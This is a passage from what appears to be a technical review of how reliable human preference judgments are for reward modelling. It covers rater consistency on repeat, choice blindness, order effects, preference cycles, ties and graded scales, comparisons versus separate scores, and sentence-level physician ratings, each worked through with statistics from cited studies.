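Those experiments used labels for single texts. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated comparisons of chatbot answers, in a study of whether people like an assistant to use what it remembers about them. Its 87 participants supplied recent queries from their ChatGPT accounts, along with personal memories. For each query, the same model wrote one answer with access to nine of those memories and another with access to none. For example, one participant had asked whether to watch some films in one sitting or over several evenings. The answer without memories said it depended on the films. The answer with memories recommended three evenings, partly because the participant usually relaxed by watching TV, and the participant rated it slightly better.

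Ten participants returned three days later and repeated 75 comparisons with their earlier choices hidden.

| Strength of first preference | Same side on repeat | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 17 of 29 | 58.6% | 41–74% |
| Strong | 34 of 46 | 73.9% | 60–84% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% | 57–77% |

The intervals, calculated with Wilson's formula for small samples, are wide because there were only 75 comparisons. The results for slight preferences are consistent with anything from frequent reversal to fair stability. The 15-point difference between strong and slight preferences has an interval from −7 to +37 points. If preference strength made no difference, a gap this large would still appear in about one sample in six.

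Even these intervals are too narrow, because they were calculated as if the 75 comparisons were independent, when only ten people made them. If answers from the same person have a correlation of just 0.1, the overall interval widens to 53–80%. Estimating the rate to within 5 percentage points would take more than 330 independent comparisons.

Participants gave the same answer 68.0% of the time, but the other 32% were not necessarily all reversals. Participants could also answer "about the same", and the study counted a move from a winner to a tie as a change. Ties made up 18% of the judgments in the main dataset. If the returning participants chose ties equally often, 13 or 14 of the 24 changes would be moves to a tie, and people who picked a winner both times would have picked the same one about 83% of the time. This is a guess, but it shows how much the reversal rate depends on the missing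 breakdown of changes.

It's unclear whether raters would repeat their choices more or less often with ordinary preference data. A language model had screened 100 candidate pairs per participant and kept the 15 with the largest differences related to memory, so few pairs were nearly identical, which should have made the choices easier to repeat. But some queries were time-sensitive. One participant had asked when to work on a presentation due the next day, and the best answer may look different three days later.

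The study describes its reward model's 72.8% accuracy on strong preferences as approaching the 73.9% consistency. But consistency, like agreement, does not set a ceiling on accuracy. In plain two-way choices, accuracy could be as high as 85% with a consistency of 73.9%.

Written rules may make raters more consistent. Raters in *Soft Measures for Extracting Causal Collective Intelligence* (2024) compared sets of cause-and-effect statements extracted from texts, and were 90.5% consistent. They had five rules for choosing a winner, such as preferring names close to the wording of the text, so their choices depended less on taste than if they had been told to "pick the answer you would rather receive". The tasks differ too much to attribute the whole difference in consistency to the rules.

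Raters remain somewhat consistent even after months. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), six annotators rated images again after five months, and their old and new ratings had a correlation of 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different annotators. One rater in *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) scored images again after six months, and the two sets of scores had a weighted kappa of 0.54. Most of the changes were to a neighbouring score.

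The same person can also be consistent on one question about a text and inconsistent on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, such as "disruption" or "return". The expert repeated this for each myth, three times in all, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. The expert largely kept the same segment boundaries (kappa of 0.47 to 0.73) but often changed the labels (0.17 to 0.29), despite having devised them. In two of the myths, the same function tended to start one step earlier or later, so the changes were not entirely random. The study had only one reader, so the exact numbers may not apply to other people.

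### Secretly swapped choices

Another way to test a choice is to swap it for the rejected option and see whether the person objects. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried this with 50 crowdworkers, who each compared 20 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. After ten of the comparisons, a new page showed a single reply and asked the participant to justify in writing why they had chosen it. Four of those ten pages secretly showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that called it their choice.

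Participants did not object to 182 of the 200 swaps, or 91%. Eleven people noticed the other 18, and the remaining 39 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant, asked to compare explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star, picked a reply that linked the name to the planet Venus. The next page showed the rejected reply, which wrongly describes Lucifer as a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

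The 91% depends on a strict criterion. Two language models read the justifications and counted a detection only if the participant explicitly wrote that the displayed reply was not the one they had selected, so criticising the reply did not count. Participants also had no second reply on the page to compare it with and no A or B label, so they had to remember a short, unfamiliar text to notice a swap. Some may have noticed but assumed the website was faulty. Nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards.

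Wu also used language models, with a manual check, to work out which reply each justification described. When participants missed the swap, their justifications fitted the reply they had originally chosen more often (69 cases, 34.5%) than the one swapped in (42 cases, 21%). Another 71 justifications (35.5%) were too vague to tell.

The 91% figure is not an error rate for preference data, because the swaps came after participants had made their choices, and ordinary data collection involves no swaps. Justifications for unnoticed swaps did not differ in length or timing from justifications for choices participants had actually made, so in a quality check, a fluent justification is poor evidence that a rater had good reasons for the choice.

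The method goes back to a 2005 experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and then used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected. Most people did not notice, and they explained why they had chosen that face. The researchers called this choice blindness.

People who miss a swap very likely still had a preference, because they usually make the same choice when asked again. *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2013) had 40 participants judge 15 pairs of faces, with three of their choices swapped, and then judge all the pairs a second time. They noticed at most a third of the swaps, even counting people who said only at the end that something had seemed odd. When there had been no swap, they picked the same face again 93.3% of the time, and 83.3% of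 the time in a second experiment.

After a swap, participants chose their original face again only 56.6% of the time in the first experiment and 61.6% in the second. Believing they had chosen a face seems to have made them like it more. Looking longer at the rejected face, without being misled about the choice, had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. So a real preference can be repeatable without interference and still change after false feedback.

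This weakens the argument that people who miss a swap had no real preference, but it doesn't show that the preferences in Wu's experiment were firm. Faces are familiar, the researchers had picked pairs that differed in attractiveness, and participants made the second choice in the same session. Wu's participants matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, little better than chance, which suggests that many of their preferences were weak. Asking them to repeat the unswapped comparisons would have been a better test of how firm their preferences were.

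Johansson and colleagues also point out that a random slip might have the same effect as a swap. Someone who prefers A but picks B by mistake may infer from the choice that B is better and pick it again later. If so, a repeat test overstates how well the original answer recorded the rater's preference.

### Order effects

Wu recounts an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

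The effect seems much smaller when people compare AI outputs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), raters favoured the second of two responses by 5.1 percentage points. Some or all of that gap may not be bias, since stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that human users mildly preferred outputs further to the right. Language models simulating those users strongly preferred whichever output came first. In one condition, they ranked the first of four outputs best 44.9% of the time and the last only 7.2%.

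The Bradley–Terry model can account for the order of the outputs by adding a small bonus for one position. On an evenly matched pair, a 5.1-point advantage (about 52.6% against 47.4%) corresponds to adding 0.1 to the quality gap. At a gap of 2, the same bonus raises the better output's chance of winning only from 88% to 89%. Order therefore matters most for close pairs, where choices are already least consistent. Randomising the order stops the bias from favouring one model, but any single choice may still depend on which order the rater saw.

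The order of the outputs can also distort a repeat test. A rater who always clicks the right-hand output will look perfectly consistent if the repeat keeps the order and perfectly inconsistent if it reverses the order. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate how similar two responses were, then repeated pairs in reverse order after a substantial delay. Reversing the order prevents raters from appearing consistent by clicking the same side, but this design cannot separate the effects of order and time. Repeating some pairs in the same order and others in reverse would separate them.

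### Cyclic choices

Noise alone can produce circular choices (A over B, B over C, C over A), so a rater who makes them is not necessarily irrational. The three comparisons have eight possible combinations of winners, and two of these are cycles, so a rater who tosses a coin each time will produce a cycle in 25% of triples on average.

Cycles become rarer as the differences between the outputs' scores grow. Suppose a rater follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and A scores 1 point above B, which scores 1 point above C. The rater picks A over B with probability 0.731, B over C with probability 0.731, and C over A with probability 0.119. Multiplying these gives a 6.4% chance of that cycle. The reverse cycle is equally likely, so the total is 12.7%.

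| Gap between neighbouring outputs | Share of triples with a cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 21% |
| 1 | 13% |
| 2 | 2.8% |
| 3 | 0.4% |

A count of cycles therefore means little without an estimate of how noisy the choices are. Their direction is more informative. Let v_AB be the logarithm of the odds that the rater picks A over B. On a single scale it equals r_A − r_B, so going round the triple gives

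v_AB + v_BC + v_CA = 0

The odds of one cycle against its reverse are e raised to this sum, so under Bradley–Terry they are always even. An excess of cycles in one direction is evidence of something other than independent random error. If a rater has circular preferences and follows each of them 70% of the time, one cycle will appear in 34.3% of triples and its reverse in 2.7%. The total of 37% is not far above the 25% expected from coin tosses, but the imbalance is clear once each comparison has been repeated enough times.

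*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits preferences into a part that fits one scale and a cyclical part. A rater's preferences can have a cyclical part even if the rater's usual choices don't form a cycle. For example, if v_AB (the strength of the preference for A over B) and v_BC are both 1 and v_CA is −0.5, the three sum to 1.5, whereas they would sum to 0 if they fit one scale. The rater still usually picks A over B, B over C and A over C, but the preference for A over C is 0.5 instead of the 2 that the other two imply.

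The psychologist Amos Tversky looked for genuine cycles in an experiment published in 1969. He offered students choices between five gambles, whose chances of winning rose in small steps from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prizes fell from $5.00 to $4.00. A student might choose the bigger prize between neighbouring gambles, where the difference in odds was hard to see, but the better odds between the two extremes, where it was obvious. Tversky selected eight students who had shown signs of this pattern in a preliminary test, and gave them each pair 20 times. For most of them, the majority choices formed a cycle. A 1985 reanalysis by Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne found that chance could explain most of these results, so even 20 repeats per pair did not settle whether the cycles were genuine.

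Raters of AI outputs could fall into the same pattern if they ignored small differences in accuracy but not large ones. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test sets of cyclic preferences from existing ratings by using a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness, to decide each comparison. These test sets do not show how often people choose that way.

Pooled answers can form a cycle even when each rater is consistent. If one rater ranks three outputs A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses this paradox to show that no reward model can represent every group's preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) similarly explains cycles in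 a single language model's choices as a mixture of several consistent rankings. A person who judges by accuracy one day and by tone the next could produce cycles in the same way. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need the same rater to judge all three pairs several times.

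## Finer answer scales, ties and stated doubt

A rater who has to name a winner gives the same answer, "A", whether A is far better or the choice felt like a guess. Repeating the comparison can separate these cases, but it is expensive. It costs less to let raters give more detail the first time, for example by reporting a tie or saying that one output is only slightly better. The extra options capture more information but make agreement figures harder to interpret, because people differ in how readily they call a tie or use a word like "much".

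### What a tie can mean

A rater might call a tie between two answers to a medical question for different reasons. The answers may give the same advice in different words, in which case the tie needs no further work. They may recommend different doses, and if the rater can't tell which is right, an expert needs to check them because one could be dangerous. Or one answer may be more accurate and the other clearer, and the rater doesn't know which should count for more. That tie needs a decision about what the developer wants.

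Datasets usually record all three as the same tie. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training reward models from graded answers, defines the middle category to include both cases where the outputs are about equal and cases where the rater is unsure.

Some ties in published data are not any rater's answer. The six grades of preference in HelpSteer3-Preference did not include a tie. Yet when Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) prepared the dataset for training in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, they removed 2,160 ties from 38,459 comparisons (5.6%). These ties must come from combining several people's answers, for example when slight preferences in opposite directions cancel out.

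Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, formally distinguish indifference from conflict. In their model, a person has several priorities with different weights and, for each pair, separately totals the weighted evidence for A and for B. The sum of the two totals measures how much is at stake, and their difference measures how clearly one option wins. The person is indifferent if the sum is below a threshold, and conflicted if the sum is above it but the difference is small relative to the sum.

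For example, suppose accuracy gives 0.40 of evidence for A and clarity gives 0.35 for B, so the sum is 0.75 and the difference is 0.05. For two nearly identical outputs, the evidence might be 0.03 for A and 0.02 for B, with a sum of 0.05 and a difference of 0.01. If a person needs a sum of at least 0.25 to care, and a difference of at least a quarter of the sum to decide, they will feel conflicted about the first pair and indifferent about the second. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference, so it treats both as close calls.

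Flanigan and Si reanalysed a set of interviews to see whether people get stuck like this. In the interviews, 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a donated kidney. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision at least once, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. One participant, torn between a patient with a dependent child and a patient who would live longer, said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision". However, the signs included hedging and self-correction, which are common in any careful speech. Few comparisons of chatbot outputs are as painful as choosing who gets a kidney, so the interviews show that people feel this conflict but not how often raters of AI outputs do.

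Flanigan and Si then simulated what happens when undecided people have to choose. The simulated people had five priorities, and a learning algorithm tried to estimate the weight of each from their choices, assuming that Bradley–Terry held. In fact, when undecided, they tossed a coin, followed their most important priority, or favoured the option most like themselves.

| How the simulated people resolved indecision | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
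|---|---|---|
| Tossing a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Following the top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Favouring the option most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

Each loss is the gap between the decision that followed from the learned weights and the best available decision, as a share of the range from best to worst. Forced answers increased the typical loss only slightly but greatly increased the largest loss.

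When the simulated people could say that they were undecided, the algorithm learned much faster. In one setting, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 (the maximum is 2), compared with 0.16 when people always chose as Bradley–Terry assumes and 0.34 when the algorithm threw away the undecided answers. An undecided answer helps because it suggests that the difference between the two options is close to zero, while a choice of A only suggests that it is above zero. Surprisingly, having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference.

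These gains are probably an upper limit for real preference data. The simulated people reported their indecision honestly, but real raters may call a tie to save effort, as Flanigan and Si acknowledge. The algorithm also picked each question to be as informative as possible, while developers usually collect comparisons in bulk.

### How ties change agreement figures

When raters can call ties, two people can give different answers without contradicting each other. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested systems that generate research proposals. Two researchers in language processing each ranked four proposals on each of ten topics, with ties allowed, and did so separately for five qualities such as novelty and clarity. Ma and colleagues turned the rankings into 150 comparisons between their own system's proposal and a rival's.

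| Outcome of the two researchers' verdicts | Share of 150 comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or both a tie | 44% |
| One a tie, the other a winner | 46% |
| Opposite winners | 10% |

The two therefore matched on 44% of the comparisons but avoided opposite verdicts on 90%. Both figures are imprecise because the 150 comparisons come from only ten topics. The 95% confidence intervals are 30–58% for exact matches and 86–94% for avoiding opposite verdicts.

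Much of the mismatch came from how often one researcher called ties. That researcher did so on 30% to 83% of the comparisons, depending on the quality judged, while the other did so on at most 17%. On clarity, they agreed on 20% of comparisons but never picked opposite winners. On feasibility, they picked opposite winners on 16.7%, the highest rate for any quality, so they seem to have really disagreed there.

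The 90% can overstate agreement because a rater who calls a tie never contradicts the other. The second researcher called few ties, so the two called a tie together on at most 17% of the comparisons and must have named the same winner on 27–44%. When both named a winner, they agreed 73–81% of the time, which is close to what other studies find with forced choices but below the 92% in the study by Yan and colleagues.

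Differences in how often judges call ties can also make AI judges look better than people. Ma and colleagues found that two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human verdicts exactly on 64–65% of comparisons, far more often than the two human researchers matched each other. But the models avoided contradicting the humans on 90–93% of comparisons, about the same as the 90% on which the humans avoided contradicting each other. The models rarely called ties, so their exact matches were probably with the researcher who also rarely called them.

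When a study allows ties, a single agreement percentage mixes differences in judgment with differences in how raters use the tie option. The study should therefore report three numbers: how often two raters gave the same answer, how often only one called a tie, and how often they picked opposite winners.

### A model with cut points

The Bradley–Terry model needs only a small extension to cover graded answers. The rater perceives the quality gap plus some random noise. Cut points then divide the range of possible perceptions into answers, much as a teacher turns marks into grades. Afsharrad and colleagues write the probability of an answer as the difference between two values of the logistic curve:

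P(answer k) = σ(c_upper − g) − σ(c_lower − g)

Here g is the quality gap r_A − r_B, c_lower and c_upper are the cut points on either side of answer k, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). With a single cut point at 0, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose A is better than B by 1 point, and raters use five answers with cut points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2.

| Answer | Perceived gap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
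| A is much better | above 2 | 26.9% |
| A is slightly better | 0.5 to 2 | 35.4% |
| Tie | −0.5 to 0.5 | 19.5% |
| B is slightly better | −2 to −0.5 | 13.5% |
| B is much better | below −2 | 4.7% |

Two raters who judge this pair independently give the same answer 25.6% of the time, which is the sum of the squares of these five numbers. If their perception were unchanged but they could only choose A or B, they would agree 60.7% of the time.

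| Options | Exact agreement | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (A or B) | 60.7% | 39.3% |
| 3 (with a tie) | 45.9% | 22.7% |
| 5 (with "slightly" and "much") | 25.6% | 22.7% |
| 7 (with "moderately" between them) | 18.5% | 22.7% |

The seven-option row adds cut points at −1.25 and 1.25. Splitting an answer cannot raise exact agreement. If raters give an answer with probability p, two raters both give it with probability p². Splitting it into two answers with probabilities p₁ and p₂ lowers the chance that they match by 2p₁p₂, the chance that they fall on different sides of the new cut point. Adding a tie option makes two raters less likely to pick opposite winners, because some weak preferences become ties, but adding grades of strength doesn't change how often they do so.

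A fall in exact agreement from 61% to 26% is therefore not evidence that finer questions confuse people. To detect confusion, researchers would have to merge the fine answers into A and B and check whether agreement is lower than with a plain two-way question. This works only without a tie option, because researchers can't know whether a rater who chose a tie would otherwise have picked A or B. Weighted kappa partly solves the problem of comparing agreement across scales, but its value still depends on the number of options and how much credit is given for each near miss.

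Unlike the raters described so far, real raters place their cut points differently, as the two researchers in Ma and colleagues' study did. If one rater calls a tie whenever the perceived gap is below 2 and another only when it is below 0.2, they can perceive every pair identically and still often give different answers. Finer scales have more cut points for raters to place differently, so they add a source of disagreement that a two-way choice mostly avoids.

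Raters seem to use the two halves of the scale in nearly the same way, needing about as large a gap to call the first output much better as to call the second much better. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted two versions of the cut-point model to the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets. In one, the cut points for "B is better" had to mirror those for "A is better", and in the other they could differ. The mirrored version scored higher on average in five of six tests on a standard benchmark for reward models.

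### Whether stated strength carries information

If the cut-point model is right, "much better" should be more reliable than "slightly better", because it takes a larger perceived gap. Khorasani and colleagues tested this on HelpSteer3-Preference, which includes each rater's answers. They hid one rater's answer on a pair and kept the case only if all the other raters preferred the same output. Then they averaged the strength of the visible answers, from 1 for a slight preference to 3 for the strongest, and checked whether the hidden rater also preferred that output.

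| Average strength of the visible answers | Hidden answers | Same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.5 | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Between 1.5 and 2.5 | 1,864 | 100% |
| 2.5 to 3 | 2,065 | 100% |

The difference between the weakest and strongest groups was 3.65 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.0 to 4.3. A larger part of the dataset, with 57,566 hidden answers, gave a difference of 4.2 points. Khorasani and colleagues conclude that a stronger preference predicts a more reproducible direction, but they caution that the 100% rates apply only where the remaining raters agree.

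Even this conclusion is doubtful, because Wang and colleagues had dropped every pair whose three closest answers spanned more than two points. The scale runs −3, −2, −1, 1, 2, 3, so answers in opposite directions could only pass the filter as −1 and 1. If either visible rater gave a strength of 2 or 3, a hidden rater who preferred the other output would have been at least three points away, and the filter would have removed the pair. The filter therefore guarantees the 100% rates, however raters behave.

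The audit's counts fit this explanation. Of the 3,236 hidden answers in the weakest group, 118 differed from the other answers for the same pair. A pair with three answers yields three usable cases if they are unanimous, but only one if there is a dissenter, because the dissenter must be the hidden answer. The audit used 2,467 pairs. If 118 had one dissenter and the other 2,349 were unanimous, they would yield 118 × 1 + 2,349 × 3 = 7,165 hidden answers, exactly the audit's total.

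The two visible raters could disagree only when both had a slight preference, which leaves no other cases for comparison. The audit therefore cannot show whether preference strength predicts direction among unfiltered answers. Testing that would require repeating the audit on the answers that Wang and colleagues collected before filtering.

Other evidence weakly suggests that the answer is yes. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, strong preferences held up better on repetition than slight ones, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Afsharrad and colleagues trained a reward model to predict preference strength and tested it on 448 HelpSteer2 pairs it had not seen. It chose the correct level out of seven for 29.7% of the pairs and came within one level for 72.5%. Always answering "tie" would probably have been exactly right for about 22%, the share of ties in the HelpSteer2 training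 data. Preference strength seems to be partly predictable from the text, but not precisely.

Strength of preference is different from confidence, even if it does predict direction. If two outputs are identical except for a spelling mistake in B, a rater can be certain that A is better and still call it only slightly better. A rater may also suspect that one of two medical answers is dangerous, and call the other much better while being unsure which one is dangerous. A single scale from "much worse" to "much better" cannot record strength and confidence separately.

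But graded answers can help researchers separate the size of a gap from the amount of noise. Khorasani and colleagues use a version of Bradley–Terry in which noise varies from prompt to prompt and the probability of picking A depends on the gap divided by the noise. Raters pick A 73% of the time whether the gap is 1 with normal noise or 2 with double the noise, so researchers cannot distinguish these cases using two-way choices.

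With the five answers from the worked example, the two cases look different. In the noisier one, "A is much better" rises from 27% to 50% and "B is much better" from 5% to 12%, while ties fall from 20% to 10%. Strong answers in both directions are a sign of a noisy prompt, but this sign is reliable only if raters keep the same cut points from one prompt to the next. If "much better" means something different for poems than for code, a change in the cut points can look like a change in the noise. Telling them apart also takes many answers per prompt, which few datasets have.

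### Comparisons against separate scores

Instead of comparing two outputs, raters can score each one separately, say from 1 to 7, and the developer can subtract one score from the other. Unlike a comparison, the scores show whether both outputs are good or both are bad. But raters have to keep their own standard in mind, and two outputs often get the same whole-number score.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both comparisons and scores for 500 pairs of outputs from a small language model. In the comparisons, people could pick either output or call them equal. The scores ran from 1 to 7, and the researchers converted each pair's scores into a winner or a tie. They report that the two formats gave different results for about 60% of pairs.

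| | Share of 500 pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner, or a tie in both formats | 40.6% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

In most of the disagreements, one format again produced a tie and the other a winner. Scores produced ties on 40.8% of pairs, partly because people gave many outputs the top score of 7, while comparisons produced ties on 30.9%. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one 66% of the time. Overall agreement was still weak, with a kappa of only 0.11, because chance alone would have produced about 33% exact matches given how often each answer occurred.

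Scores and comparisons disagree about as often as people disagree when they all make comparisons. In a separate check on comparisons, Bansal and colleagues matched one person's answers against the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1% agreement between scores and comparisons. The disagreement between formats therefore doesn't by itself show that people apply different standards in each. Bansal and colleagues do find examples of different standards, such as a dense output that people preferred in the comparison but marked down in the scores for not following the instructions.

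So ordinary noise could explain most of the conflict between formats. Bansal and colleagues also found that the pairs where the formats disagreed were closer in quality, and that people's comparisons of them varied more, as we would expect from noise. A change of standards may also contribute, but measuring its effect would require the same people to answer twice in each format.

Researchers often assume that comparisons are more reliable than scores because comparing is easier. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested this with German-to-English machine translations in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. Sixteen students scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and 14 others compared the same translations in 400 pairs, with "no preference" as an option. Each group saw a quarter of its items twice. The table gives Krippendorff's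 alpha.

| | Between raters | Same rater, repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Scores from 1 to 5 | 0.231 | 0.401 |
| Scores adjusted for each rater's habits | 0.282 | 0.401 |
| Comparisons | 0.239 | 0.509 |

Without adjustment, scores and comparisons were about equally reliable between raters. Individual raters seemed more consistent with themselves when comparing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by that rater's spread significantly raised agreement on the scores. With this adjustment, a strict rater's 3 can count the same as a generous rater's 4. Comparisons can't be adjusted in a similar way because picking a winner doesn't show how strict or generous a rater is.

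This result is more striking because Kreutzer and colleagues had picked pairs that differed a lot in estimated quality but little in length, which should have made the winners easy to spot. Scores had the higher alpha when the researchers kept only the most self-consistent raters (0.506, against 0.391 for comparisons), but comparisons had the higher alpha when they instead removed the translations with the most varied judgments (0.352, against 0.324 for scores). Small gaps between the formats mean little, because different people gave the scores and the comparisons, and alpha treats the two kinds of answer differently.

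A more recent study found a clear advantage for comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. Using the same experts and paintings for both formats removes the main weakness of the translation study. For each expert and quality, the researchers derived one ranking from the comparisons and another from the scores. They then measured how well the experts agreed in each format using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts rank the paintings identically and close to 0 when their rankings are unrelated. It averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and was higher for comparisons in 14 of 15 combinations of quality and type of painting.

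The ranking from comparisons used more judgments than the ranking from scores, so it averaged out far more noise. Each expert gave a painting one score per quality but compared it with about 24 others. Scores from 1 to 5 also leave many of the 50 paintings in a category tied, which limits how precisely the scores can rank them. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage when the number of judgments was equal. The result supports using comparisons to rank a fixed set of items, but it may not carry over to chatbot outputs because the experts were judging paintings by established criteria.

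Zhao and colleagues use comparisons to put the paintings in order, and then use paintings whose scores the experts agreed on to fix where "3" or "4" lies on the scale. Two statistical methods gave nearly identical results with these fixed points but diverged substantially without them. This approach could suit developers who need to know both which output is better and whether either is good enough to use.

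### Information and noise per answer

A finer answer can give a developer more information about the quality gap, but it may also be noisier. The cut-point model can be used to calculate the gain in Fisher information, which determines how many answers it takes to estimate a quantity to a given precision. The table shows how many two-way answers it would take to match 100 finer ones, using the cut points from the worked example.

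| Quality gap | 3 options | 5 options | 7 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 117 | 126 | 130 |
| 1 | 126 | 157 | 163 |
| 3 | 155 | 444 | 448 |

Finer answer scales help a great deal when the gap between two outputs is wide, but only modestly when it is narrow. Nearly everyone picks A whether the gap is 3 or 5, so only the strength of their preference shows the difference. Going from five options to seven adds almost nothing. At a gap of 1, five options give 57% more information than two, although raters agree exactly less than half as often. Choosing a scale by its agreement rate would therefore favour the less informative one.

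The calculation assumes that finer questions do not make perception noisier and that all raters use the same, known cut points. The gain at a gap of 1 would disappear if the effort of choosing among five options widened the noise by about a quarter, or if each five-option answer took 57% longer. A developer who only wants to know which output is better gains less than the table shows, because much of the extra information is about the size of the gap.

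Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, make a stronger case for fine scales. They convert each rater's answer to a number, such as 1 for "A is better", 0.75 for "A is slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. Their proof assumes that, on average, these numbers equal the share of the population that prefers A. Under that assumption, graded labels never make a reward model more prone to fitting noise than two-way labels do, and usually make it less prone. To help meet the assumption, they suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that output.

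The worked example shows that the assumption is demanding, because it in effect requires every rater to know what the population thinks. At a gap of 1, 73% of people prefer A. Under Liu and colleagues' process for generating labels, 92% of raters would call A "slightly better", 8% would call a tie, and nobody would prefer B. The variance of the labels would fall from 0.197 with two options to 0.004 with five.

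If raters instead perceive the gap through noise, as in the cut-point model, the variance falls only to 0.082, and the average label is 0.67 instead of 0.73, so the labels understate the preference for A. Finer answers still reduce the variance by more than half, but they introduce a bias that depends on where raters place their cut points.

The experiments by Liu and colleagues share this limitation, because a reward model produced all the labels in a way that satisfied the assumption. The results therefore estimate what finer labels could achieve with ideal raters. On a benchmark unlike the training data, one small model reached 76.7% accuracy with two-way labels, 80.2% with three levels and 81.0% with five. A second reached 82.4% with two-way labels and 85.8% with either of the finer scales. On data similar to the training set, the differences were under half a percentage point.

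The choice between comparisons and scores involves a similar trade-off. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2016), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, proved that as answers accumulate, the error in estimating items' quality shrinks at the same rate with either format. The errors differ only by a constant factor, which depends on how noisy each kind of answer is. Finding out which format is better therefore requires measuring the noise in both.

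If two outputs are nearly equal in quality and the noise in rater judgments follows a bell curve, recording only the winner keeps 64% (2/π) of the information in the perceived difference. Two perfectly fine-grained scores would keep all of it. A comparison is therefore more informative than two such scores only if seeing the outputs side by side makes the perceived difference at least 20% less noisy than subtracting separate scores would.

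That seems likely for outputs that share most of their wording, where a rater can look at the sentence that differs. It is less likely for two long reports with little in common, which the rater may have to judge one at a time. Scoring four outputs also takes fewer judgments than comparing every pair (four rather than six). But rounding to whole numbers loses some of the information in the scores, and raters use the scale differently, which adds noise unless the same rater scores all four.

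## Asking about parts of an output or about single qualities

A rater may prefer one of two medical answers because it is laid out more clearly, because the other gives a wrong dose, or for both reasons. Finer rating scales don't show which. Developers can instead ask about part of the output, such as one sentence, or about one quality, such as correctness. They can also combine the two and ask whether a single sentence is correct. Raters agree more about some qualities than about which output is better overall, but less about others, even though narrower questions sound easier.

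### Judging sentences instead of whole answers

*CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested the sentence format on 100 questions that patients had asked a health app. Each question had three answers, one each from doctors, GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Six physicians judged the 300 answers, with three judging each one. They rated the whole answer in one format and up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted in the full text, in the other.

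In both formats, physicians rated how far they agreed with three statements: that the text fits current medical knowledge (correctness), that it addresses the patient's question (relevance), and that it communicates risks. The researchers reduced the five rating options to three before measuring agreement, and combined the sentence ratings into one verdict per answer. An answer counted as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as communicating risks if any sentence did so.

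| Quality | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined into a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

The table gives Randolph's kappa, which assumes that people answering at random would choose each option equally often. With three options, a kappa of 0.74 corresponds to 83% agreement and 0.90 to 93%. On relevance, agreement fell from 81% to 55%.

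Bologna and colleagues suggest that some qualities can be judged from a single sentence and others only from the whole answer. For example, one patient asked whether the acne drug Accutane is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby. A physician can check the statement that Accutane is a form of vitamin A without reading anything else. Relevance is harder to judge. The statement that the drug treats severe acne answers neither of the patient's questions but is useful background, so two physicians could reasonably rate it differently. Whether an answer communicates the risks depends partly on what it leaves out, so a physician has to read the whole answer to judge that. One physician called the highlighted sentences "kind of tricky" because they still had to be read in context.

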